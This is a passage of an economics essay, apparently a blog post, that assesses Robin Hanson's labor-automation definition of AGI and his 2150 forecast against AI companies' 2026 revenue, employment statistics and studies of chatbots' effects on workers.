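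So Alexander and Hanson could agree on every fact about the 2030s and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Alexander's framing is more useful in an argument because it shows where two people differ. With Hanson's rule alone, someone who doubts that AI will be clever enough and someone who thinks companies are slow would both just say "later". With Alexander's framing, the first disputes the date of AGI and the second disputes the length of the gap.

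Others use remote work as the standard. *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, a question on the prediction market site Manifold, uses the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could hire much as it would a remote employee. Passing a long conversation test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a human, isn't necessarily enough. In the 2025 podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also discuss the date in terms of the full automation of remote work. This standard is much harder to meet than a benchmark, but it leaves out physical jobs.

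Forecasters often assume that AGI will come well before the end of work. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population* (2024) was that about 48% of adults would have jobs, compared with roughly 60% today. Only 16 people had answered, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23% to 60%. But if they are roughly right, AGI in the usual sense could exist for several years before it counted as AGI under Hanson's rule.

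### Hard cases

The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. They expected the last to be solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 27 years. That is about 2050, three years after the date for machines beating people at *every* task, so the two forecasts are inconsistent. When asked which jobs were likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs. But an AI could solve a famous math problem without taking many people's jobs. Most American adults are still in the labor force, and The Guardian (2026) reported in July that AI's effect on employment had so far fallen short of expectations.

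Under the labor-automation criterion, solving an open problem in mathematics doesn't make an AI human-level. That verdict has some merit, because few people prove theorems for a living, and an open problem, like a game of Go, is conveniently exact and has an answer others can check. But it seems strange to say that a machine which can solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians for generations is below human level because people still work as cashiers. The verdict makes much more sense for someone asking what will happen to workers than for someone asking how fast science will move or how dangerous AI might be.

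**Jobs the law keeps for people.** Grace and colleagues told their respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Hanson's rule has no such exemption, but it only requires machines to do most of the work, so a few judges and jurors don't matter. The Barnett bet sets its threshold at 10% labor force participation, so about a sixth of today's labor force could keep working. If laws kept a fifth in work, participation would stay at around 12%, and the bet would never come due however capable the machines were.

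People might also keep jobs without any law protecting them. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that some human work would survive even after AI capable of nearly all work had spread everywhere. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, expects more leisure but no mass unemployment. He appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the job that sacrifices the least output elsewhere. Suppose an hour of AI time earns $100 designing drugs and saves $20 doing the accounts. As long as computing is scarce, the company will use it on drugs and keep its bookkeeper, even if the AI is better at bookkeeping. Nearly everyone could have a job in such an economy while AI produced most of the value.

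An AI that did every desk job but no physical work would easily count as AGI for Alexander, though probably not for Hanson. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, Barnett used a language model to sort tasks and found that about 34% could be done remotely. This figure is rough, and the share of wages might be higher, but it is well short of a majority. Many office workers who lost their jobs would also look for physical jobs, so they would still count as part of the labor force.

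Labor force participation can fall without any automation, because people retire. Suppose 80 of every 100 adults are under 65, and 75% of them participate, compared with 20% of older adults. Overall participation is then 64%. If the population ages until only 60 of every 100 adults are under 65, it drops to 53%. The economists and other groups surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected small declines by 2030 that fit this kind of demographic change.

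The usual way to remove the effect of aging is to count only people aged 25 to 54. After Hanson debated AI and jobs with Daniel Colson on Twitter, traders on Manifold's *In 20 years, will the employment:population ratio for prime-age Americans* put a 50% chance on fewer than 70% of that age group having jobs in 2043. Hanson and Barnett don't need this adjustment. Even a country made up entirely of people over 65 would have participation of 20% in the example above, so aging could hardly push the rate below their 10% threshold. But a threshold so low that only automation could plausibly push participation below it will also be crossed very late.

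### Too late to be a warning

Many people want a date for AGI so that they can prepare for it, and for them this lateness is the main objection to the criterion. By the time machines do most of the work, much of what they wanted to prepare for has already happened. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His even-odds figure for the diffusion gap was ten years. So he expects that superhuman AI will probably exist before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading. If he is right, people who wait for the jobs data will learn that human-level AI has arrived some years after much stronger AI already exists.

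Hanson can date AGI by the jobs machines do and still act on earlier warning signs. He suggested to AI Impacts that experts could list the things that make real problems hard, record which of them AI can handle, and use the list to tell people when to start preparing. He also expects AI to go wrong on a small scale first, as cars do, so people can learn from actual accidents. He has also proposed insurance that would pay out if machines took most jobs.

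Employment figures can also give earlier signs if people look at single occupations. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander that the economy would stay normal for three years. Under the terms Manifold listed, deBoer would lose if even one official category of occupation lost half its jobs. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of job losses.

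How much warning this gives depends on the speed of the change. In Christiano's example, where AI's output triples every year, AI produces about 4% of the world's output three years before it produces half, 10% two years before, and 25% one year before. An attentive observer would get perhaps three years of warning, provided that the 4% stood out from other changes in the economy. Employment data, like Hanson's automation ratings, would give no warning of an AI that became dangerous in a laboratory before anyone had put it to work.

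Benchmarks can at least measure an AI at that stage. Anyone who took GDPval as a forecast of immediate mass job losses got a false alarm, but if the danger is great enough, a few false alarms are better than an alarm that comes too late. Epoch AI proposes something in between, in which people in many occupations would pick real tasks from their own work, try them on new models at regular intervals, and record where the models fail. This is close to Hanson's list of obstacles. It is less rigorous than a benchmark and would take up a lot of people's time, but it could show that a model with a professional's score still can't do the professional's job, and when that changes.

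## AI's share of the world's pay as a measure of distance

Hanson also uses the share of the world's pay that goes to AI as a measure, and he cited it to explain his estimate of 2150 for human-level AI. This share can change before employment figures do, since those change only after machines have displaced people.

### The Return answer

The magazine Return asked six contributors for the year by which they were 50% confident that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, answered roughly 2150. He argued in one short paragraph that the world economy pays far more for the contributions of human workers than for those of machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's fraction had long been very low, he wrote, and was "rising very slowly". He thought the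 time to worry about AI displacing people would come once that fraction was high. He put wide uncertainty around 2150 but was pretty sure that human-level AI wouldn't come within thirty years. He offered to bet on that, as he had offered in 2014 to bet on computer spending.

Pay has advantages as a measure. It leaves out impressive demonstrations that nobody can use, since they earn nothing, and it can pick up an AI that does a tenth of somebody's job long before anyone loses the job. Pay also fits Hanson's labor-automation criterion, since machines that did most of the paid work would presumably collect a lot of the money.

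Hanson almost certainly gave his date of 2150 before ChatGPT came out, though Blaze Media, which now hosts the answers, doesn't date them. He named GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems in the news. Another contributor, the independent AI researcher Max Anton Brewer, answered the same two questions in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* A nearly identical copy of Brewer's answer, Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), carries a note that it was for the magazine's fall 2022 edition. Hanson kept his method after ChatGPT. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira describes him in 2024 as still extrapolating from the jobs AI had taken, and still saying that AGI could take a hundred years.

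Brewer predicted AGI by 2025. The Metaculus forecast was 2028 at the time and had been getting earlier, so Brewer extrapolated that trend to the point where the forecast date would match the current date. Hanson also extrapolated a trend, but arrived at a date 125 years later than Brewer's.

Hanson's answer also describes what happens once renting human-level AI costs no more than hiring a human worker. In a few months, an ordinary factory produces goods worth about as much as the factory itself. If factories could make everything they need, the economy could double every few months, but they can't make workers, and the human population takes decades to double. AI workers would remove that limit, and he thought the world economy might then go from doubling every fifteen years to every few months, about sixty times as fast.

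A small AI share of the world's pay is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If AI's part of the economy started doubling every three months while the rest stayed about the same size, it would grow from 0.1% of the total to 10% in about 20 months. We could have learned very little from a long, slow rise beforehand about when this faster growth would start.

The pay measure also can't show how close we are to brain emulations, which Hanson guessed in the same answer were a bit more likely than language models to be the first human-level AI. Half an emulated brain does no useful work, so emulations could be one year away or two hundred and still earn nothing. The measure suits an AI that becomes useful a little at a time, which describes language models much better than emulations.

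### A deadline for innovation

In a later blog post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. People are having fewer children, so he expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then fall. He expects the economy to shrink with it and innovation to "grind to a halt" until well after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later. If cheap human-level AI arrives before the population falls too far, machines can replace the missing people and growth can continue.

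To estimate how much innovation is left, he supposes that the economy grows at its usual rate for thirty more years and then shrinks forever. The shrinking economy still innovates, but less each year, so its output over the whole future adds up to a finite total. He then asks how long a growing economy of the same starting size would take to produce that total. Suppose the growing economy doubles every *D* years and the shrinking one halves every *H* years. Leaving out a constant that they share, the first produces *D* × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) in *T* years and the second produces *H* over all time. Setting the two equal gives:

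*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If women have an average of 1.48 children, population halves every 60 years and *T* is about 43 years. Adding the first thirty years gives 73 years' worth of innovation, as much as steady growth would have produced by about 2097 (which implies that Hanson was writing around the end of 2023). The total is 92 years' worth with 1.68 children per woman and 58 with 1.05. Hanson concluded that the world has less than roughly sixty to ninety years' worth left. These are years of progress at the familiar rate, so the last of them would be spread over a long decline. He thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI in that time.

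The pause doesn't fit well with Hanson's earlier estimate of 2150, which was 128 years away in 2022. If human-level AI needs 128 years of progress at the usual rate, and the world has at most about ninety years of such progress left, human-level AI will come after the pause. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson more or less accepts this. He writes that his default vision used to be a rapidly growing world, and is now an economic decline and innovation pause that starts in about forty years and lasts several centuries. Human-level AI before then has become one of the "off chances". On the Cognitive Revolution podcast in 2024, he discussed its prospects over the next 60 to 90 years and over the next 1,000.

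A median is a poor summary of a forecast like this, which has two separate peaks. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and a 60% chance of arriving after 2400, which leaves no chance of a date in between, such as 2150. The median is later than 2400. If the chance of arrival before 2100 rises to 55% and the chance of arrival after 2400 falls to 45%, the median jumps to before 2100, although the person has changed their mind only slightly.

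*Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, a seminar from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compared two results from similar growth models. In the 2017 result, automating production or research speeds up growth, perhaps without limit. In the 2020 result, a shrinking population slows innovation, and living standards can decline. Which result applies depends on how much of the work machines take over before the population disappears.

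Hanson's deadline seems too strict, because AI wouldn't have to reach human level to prevent the pause. A population that halves every 60 years shrinks by about 1.2% a year. If output per person grows that fast, the economy stays the same size, and by Hanson's own rule innovation continues at the same rate. AI well short of human level might produce that growth. Hanson grants that the economy might at first shrink more slowly than population, but he doesn't count on partial automation to make up the difference. One of his readers also suspected that he had the causation backwards, since innovation is what allowed population to grow.

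In his most recent long statement, an interview with Info-Tech Research Group from about 2026, he still expected the decline. He thinks insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, may displace the present civilization within a few centuries, and that there could be several cycles of rise and fall before anyone fixes the underlying problem. He said that advanced AI would plausibly solve the shortage of people if we let AIs multiply freely, though AIs that all shared one culture might run into the same trouble later. When the interviewer asked about technology over the next ten to twenty years, he replied that he cares about the long run and isn't that interested in the latest press releases, and he didn't offer a new date. So his clearest revision since 2022 has been to move human-level AI later, while many other forecasters moved it earlier.

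### The calculation with 2026 sales

In his answer to Return, Hanson doesn't say what AI's share was or how fast it was rising, so we can't check how he got 2150 from them. But we can do the calculation with current figures.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Together the two companies were selling about $118 billion a year. That is about 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), the roughly $120 trillion of goods and services that the world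 economy produces in a year.

Hanson didn't define a "high" share, so take 10% as an example. The share then has to grow a hundredfold. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year, this takes log(100) / log(1 + *g*) years:

- If the share triples every year, it takes about 4 years and reaches 10% in early 2031.
- If it grows by 50% a year, it takes about 11 years, until 2038.
- If it grows by 20% a year, it takes about 25 years, until early 2052.

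The last of these falls roughly when Hanson's thirty years run out. For the share to reach 10% as late as 2150, it would have to grow by less than 4% a year from now on. Although AI's share is tiny today, the date it reaches 10% depends almost entirely on how fast it grows.

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined quarterly revenue rose more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from about $5 billion to $27 billion, while the world economy grew by a few percent. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold from $1.4 billion. OpenAI's almost tripled to $10 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

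Hanson argued from two factual premises, that AI's share of the world's pay was very low and that it was rising very slowly. The share is still very low, but it is no longer rising slowly, at least for now, and his estimate that human-level AI was more than a century away depended on that slow rise. He could still get a date like 2150 by arguing that growth will soon collapse, or that money earned by language models is no sign of progress toward doing everything people do. But he would need evidence other than the pay figures to support either argument.

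One of the guests on *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* warned in 2025 against literal extrapolation from either side. He said that people who expect full automation of remote work by 2027 or 2030 feel that they are extending a trend, but no trend line reaches that point. He added that AI had automated so little of the economy that extrapolating from that fraction, as "Robin Hanson likes to do", would give an estimate of centuries. A year later, the same extrapolation using AI sales gives anywhere from four to twenty-five years.

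Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, writes that many people dismissed the idea of human-level AI within a few decades because the case for it rested on hunches and long chains of argument, and they asked for clear empirical trends instead. Schubert shares some of that caution but is no longer sure that it favors long timelines. Hanson reasonably asked for the trend in what AI earns, and that trend has since turned sharply upward.

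### What sales leave out

Sales are price times quantity, so AI's sales can stay flat while the amount of work it does rises steeply. If AI does ten times as much work next year at a tenth of the price, its sales don't change. Free use adds nothing to sales either. When someone gets a correct answer from a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser, the world economy may even look smaller.

The same problem affects the 10% threshold. Workers receive around half of the world's income, or about $60 trillion. Suppose AI could do all of their work and competition pushed its price down to a tenth of their wages. AI companies would then collect $6 trillion, which is 5% of today's GWP and only half of the share that counts as "high". This isn't a forecast, because the economy would probably grow a great deal and scarce computing might keep prices up. But it shows that AI could receive a low share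 of the world's pay while doing a large share of the work.

In other ways, sales overstate AI's share. GWP counts only the value each company adds, while sales include what AI companies pay for chips, electricity and rented data centers. Sales also cover staff salaries, so part of the "AI" pay goes to people, who are at the top of Hanson's ranking. Some customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and others are trying AI out and may cancel.

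Prices may also be high because computing is scarce. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in July 2026 that the cost of a given amount of computing had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous decade. But the rent for an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December. Wiblin thinks the likely reason is that the usefulness of AI was growing even faster than the supply of chips. The higher rent is good evidence of demand, but it also means that some of the growth in sales could disappear if supply caught up.

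Sales do rule out one skeptical view. Wiblin found little productive use for AI three or four years ago and regarded it mostly as a toy, but thinks it is hard to get people to spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless. Nor was Anthropic simply selling below cost to attract customers. The margin between what it charged and what it cost to run the models had risen from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. (Training new models is a separate and enormous expense, and both companies made an operating loss in the third quarter.)

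The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has used sales in a way much closer to Hanson's. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that real AGI would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because hiring is risky and a company could copy an AI that had already proved itself. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he expects that employers would spend trillions on AGI. The AI labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower, which Patel took as a sign that the models were nowhere near as capable as people.

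This argument is better than Hanson's in one respect, because it explains why capable AI would earn a lot quickly. But the gap was smaller than Patel said. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, that is about 1,500 times the two companies' sales in the third quarter of 2025, which were running at about $20 billion a year. The gap was therefore about three orders of magnitude. With sales at $118 billion a year, the factor is about 250. Patel may well have been right about what the models could do at the time, and measured in orders of magnitude, only about a quarter of the gap has closed in little over a year.

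### Counting the rest of AI

OpenAI and Anthropic are only part of the industry. Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese labs also sell AI or build it into other products, and many companies run free models on their own computers without paying a developer. Hanson's category presumably also includes the older machine learning that picks advertisements and detects card fraud. The earnings of such systems are hard to estimate because, for example, advertisers aren't billed separately for AI's part in choosing an advertisement.

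OpenAI and Anthropic count their sales differently. In September, many outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) cites sources who said someone had adjusted that figure upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Using $70 billion would raise the share only from 0.10% to about 0.12%.

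Much larger errors matter less than they seem to. These are the years until the share reaches 10%, from three different starting points:

| Share now | Tripling yearly | Growing 50% a year | Growing 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| 1% | 2 | 6 | 13 |

If all AI earns ten times as much as these two companies, the date comes only two years earlier if revenue triples each year, and about 13 years earlier if it grows 20% a year. The bigger problem with looking at only two companies is that it distorts the growth rate. They are the fastest-growing part of the industry, and some of their sales may replace spending on older AI products. AI as a whole could have a share larger than 0.1% but be growing much more slowly than fivefold a year.

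Spending on equipment gives a larger but less useful number, because Hanson's measure is about what AI earns, and companies spend this money in the hope of selling AI later. At the latest quarterly rate, NVIDIA's data center sales would come to about $430 billion a year, or 0.36% of GWP. Wiblin puts the industry's investment for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion and estimates that the data centers will have to bring in about $600 billion a year for the investment to pay off.

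### How long the growth can last

Anthropic's twelvefold growth was unusual because it was already selling billions of dollars' worth a year. A company that goes from one customer to twelve has grown as fast, but nobody would project that rate forward for ten years. AI's share of the world's pay can't pass 100%, so its growth must eventually slow. If the share tripled every year, it would go from 10% to 90% in two years.

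Wiblin's own example shows how sensitive these projections are. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, and over the previous five and a half months it had grown at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would equal today's entire world economy in early 2028. Wiblin used this naive extrapolation to show how extreme the short-term trend was, and cautioned that the averages covered very short periods.

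The trend broke almost immediately. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only about 47% from the second to the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still nearly fivefold a year. But that one quarter's figures delayed the date by more than three years, so the same naive calculation now reaches the size of the world economy in 2031 instead of 2028.

OpenAI's slowdown looks more serious. Its annualized revenue in late November was roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is "rapidly growing". In July, Wiblin thought the two companies were on track for a combined rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need to be at $150 billion, more than twice its rate in the third quarter. Two flat months are too few to establish a plateau, and OpenAI may have lost some customers to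 Anthropic, which wouldn't slow the industry as a whole. But anyone who extrapolated the spring's growth to December was probably much too optimistic.

The growing supply of computing is a reason, beyond the past trend, to expect AI companies' sales to keep growing. Wiblin says the world's supply has been tripling every year. If AI companies earn about the same from each unit of computing, their sales can triple too. Sales have recently grown faster than that, which fits with rising chip rents, but rents can't rise by half every year for long. So sales could plausibly keep tripling for as long as the supply does. Supply growth may slow, because the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Chipmakers can get more out of each machine with better designs, or switch machines from other products to AI chips, but eventually they will have no more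 machines to switch.

If growth fell to 20% a year, AI's share would reach 10% at about the time Hanson expects world population to peak. If growth fell to 10% a year, the share would take 48 years to reach that level, until about 2075, and population would by then have been falling for two decades. Hanson's innovation pause is therefore a serious obstacle only if AI's growth slows to a small fraction of its present rate within the next few years and stays slow.

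## What the small effect on jobs does and does not show

AI companies' sales have multiplied, but most people have kept their jobs. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), down from 4.4% at the end of 2025. Slow-takeoff economists can also argue from this that AI isn't close to replacing workers in general. If it were, it would already be replacing many of them, and we would see a larger effect on employment and wages than we do.

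In a 2019 blog post, *Automation*, Hanson gave a reason for the first step. He wrote that most revolutions "grow from precursor trends". At a Democratic presidential debate that October, a moderator had told the candidates that automation could take about a quarter of American jobs in ten years. Hanson thought that if a change that big had begun, a broad study of recent automation ought to find signs of it.

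### Twenty years of automation ratings

Hanson did such a study with Keller Scholl of the Pardee RAND Graduate School. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used the O*NET ratings that Hanson had described to AI Impacts. They looked for what best predicted a job's rating, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019.

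Pay, employment and two published scores of how vulnerable each job was to future automation explained about 15% of the variation. They added little to the 25 mundane job features Hanson had also mentioned, which explained about 55%. The strongest of these features was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was how much the worker repeats the same tasks. Both are typical of factory work, such as in a bottling plant, rather than of the jobs people expected deep learning to take.

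Scholl and Hanson's main finding was that these predictors hadn't changed in twenty years, although a new kind of automation should have spread into new kinds of job. The average rating didn't change significantly either. But they found that jobs had gradually taken on more of the features that go with automation, enough to raise the expected rating by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest shift compared with the differences between jobs.

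They admitted that the experts' standards might have drifted. An expert in 2019 might call a job "moderately automated" that an expert in 1999 would have called "highly automated", so automation could have increased greatly while the ratings stayed the same. The data are also sparse. With 1,505 reports on 832 jobs, there are fewer than two per job over the whole period, so at most 673 can record a change since an earlier report on the same job. A real shift in a few dozen office jobs could easily have gone unnoticed.

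Scholl and Hanson also concluded that workers have "little to fear if such a revolution does come", because past increases in automation hadn't predicted changes in pay or employment. This doesn't follow, because the automation they studied mostly took over part of a job and left the rest to people. Their results therefore can't show what would happen to workers if a machine did the whole job.

Their data end three years before ChatGPT. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to his post on the published version, *No Recent Automation Revolution*. He wrote that, according to Scholl, five more years of data didn't change the results much. Those years extend the ratings to about 2024, when people had been using ChatGPT for at most two years. We need studies of language model users to find out what effect the models have had.

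### Danish workers with chatbots

The most careful evidence of a small effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that they expected chatbots to affect first, including software developers, customer support staff, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, so Humlum and Vestergaard could compare how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that already existed, which matters because chatbot users earned more than non-users even before ChatGPT came out.

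Humlum and Vestergaard found that after two years, chatbots had about zero effect on earnings and hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They found no gains even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hadn't grown or shrunk compared with the others.

In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out effects larger than 1% and put the average time saving at 3%. The result has held up, but with a looser bound. With savings of 3%, we shouldn't expect much effect on pay. If employers passed on half of the gain, earnings would rise by 1.5%, which the revised study can't rule out. So the study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had no large effect on their users' pay. It is weaker evidence of how far AI is from replacing those users, especially since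 the records stop in December 2024 and AI has improved a great deal since.

Humlum and Vestergaard, who aren't part of Hanson's group, don't take their result as a sign that nothing is happening. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written with AI. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupations. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average. Humlum and Vestergaard think companies reorganize work first, and pay and hours change later. If they are right, we should expect little change in the statistics at first, whether the eventual effect is large or small.

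### Young workers in exposed jobs

An average near zero can also hide losses in one group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such a group in records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle speed up or do.

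Overall, they found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, though the estimates aren't precise enough to exclude a small one. For workers aged 35 to 40, a loss of up to about six percentage points in the most exposed jobs, compared with the least exposed, would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

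The young workers' losses hardly affect total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed jobs at the start. The 21-point difference in growth therefore comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, which is easy to miss when total employment is growing by 6%.

The effect is also easy to miss because companies did it by hiring less, which doesn't show up in layoffs. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022, but companies have taken on fewer new ones. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, many employers told the Federal Reserve that even modest use of AI would let them leave some jobs unfilled or skip a year's entry-level recruits.

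The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in a simple comparison that doesn't adjust for what was happening at each firm. That is slower growth than the paper's successive headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% suggest, because the first two came from a statistical model that did make this adjustment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

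### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and there are three good reasons for doubt.

The first is education, because something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations is about 18 percentage points, and the comparison could have detected a gap of about 7. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the gap halves to about 9 points, and the comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. But language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect.

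Exposed jobs were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. They boomed in the pandemic compared with other jobs, and have since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their 2018 and 2019 level, a drop that a return to normal doesn't explain.

Finally, in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points and may have been zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is more than 20 points in both. So the payroll figures are probably about right for office work and too high for the economy as a whole.

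In Denmark, young workers' share of employment in exposed occupations has also fallen, by about 0.6 percentage points from roughly 8%. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. They calculate that the workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of the decline, less than a quarter of it. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies start using AI and then stop hiring juniors.

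AI could still be reducing hiring in ways that don't show up as a difference between companies that use it and companies that don't. A company might freeze hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, whether or not it uses AI yet. A company that doesn't use AI might also lose business because its customers do. For example, a translation agency's clients might use ChatGPT instead.

The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards thinks an ordinary slowdown explains almost everything about young workers. In a Platformer interview, *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she points out that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2022 and that the labor market has been weakening since that summer. When many people apply for each job, employers can ask for several years' experience at the same pay, so entry-level jobs disappear even without AI. Brynjolfsson and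 colleagues checked whether the occupations exposed to AI are just the ones that suffer when interest rates rise, and the gap barely changed. But their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not work well for office jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe other studies from 2026, with mixed results. Tucker found in government records that fewer young people were entering exposed work. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which would be a more serious sign than slow hiring. But Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, and Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of AI's apparent effect. AI is probably responsible for some of the young workers' gap, but nobody has a reliable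 estimate of how much.

### The official figures

The latest official figures don't look like the start of mass replacement, but they aren't entirely reassuring. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. This means little by itself, because a monthly change has to be about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If AI had taken 50,000 jobs in a single month, the loss would have been too small to detect in that month's survey.

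Unemployment fell in November partly because people stopped looking for work. The labor force has shrunk by about a million people in a year, as Rainey reports, so unemployment can stay low while companies create few jobs. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so the average hour of work now buys slightly less. Competition from AI could cause this, but so could ordinary inflation.

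Office workers as a group seem to be doing fine. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was only 2.6% in October, and professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year. Building AI also creates some jobs. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributes partly to the huge investment in AI. Such jobs could offset losses elsewhere while the investment lasts.

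### How much a quiet labor market tells us

In *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), Tawil explains that people who expect mass unemployment soon assume that AI will be able to do most of the tasks in white-collar jobs, that employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and that too few new jobs will appear to replace the old ones. If any of these assumptions is false, mass unemployment won't happen soon. Its absence therefore doesn't show that AI lacks the ability. Companies may be adopting it slowly, or the people they no longer need may be finding other work.

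Even if companies adopt AI at once, employment in a job may not fall until AI does nearly all of the work. Suppose 100 bookkeepers each handle 10 clients, and AI takes over half of the work at almost no cost. Each bookkeeper can now handle 20 clients, and competition halves the price. If twice as many businesses then pay for bookkeeping, all 100 bookkeepers still have work. If AI does 90% of the work, each bookkeeper can handle 100 clients at a tenth of the original price, and if demand rises to ten times its original level, all 100 still have work, but once AI does all of the work, no bookkeepers are needed.

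In this example, employment doesn't reflect progress until the very end, because demand grows as fast as the price falls. If businesses wanted no more bookkeeping than before, there would be 50 bookkeepers at the halfway point and 10 at 90%, and employment would track progress closely. Real occupations fall somewhere between these two cases. Weak-link models of the economy, in which the slowest step limits the whole, give another reason to expect delay.

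The strength of this evidence depends on which dates we compare. Suppose someone gives even odds to AI replacing most workers in five years or in fifty. They might put the chance of an effect on jobs as small as today's at 95% if replacement is fifty years away and 60% if it is five years away. Seeing such a small effect should then raise their probability of the later date from 50% to 61%. If the choice is between one year and fifty, again at even odds, and the chance of such a small effect one year before replacement is only 10%, the probability of the later date rises to 90%.

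These percentages are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The jobs data are good evidence that AI won't replace most workers next year, but weak evidence about whether it will in the early 2030s. We would expect a small effect on jobs now whether AI replaces most workers in 2050 or in 2150, so the data give very little support to Hanson's long timeline.

### Every earlier warning had the same excuse

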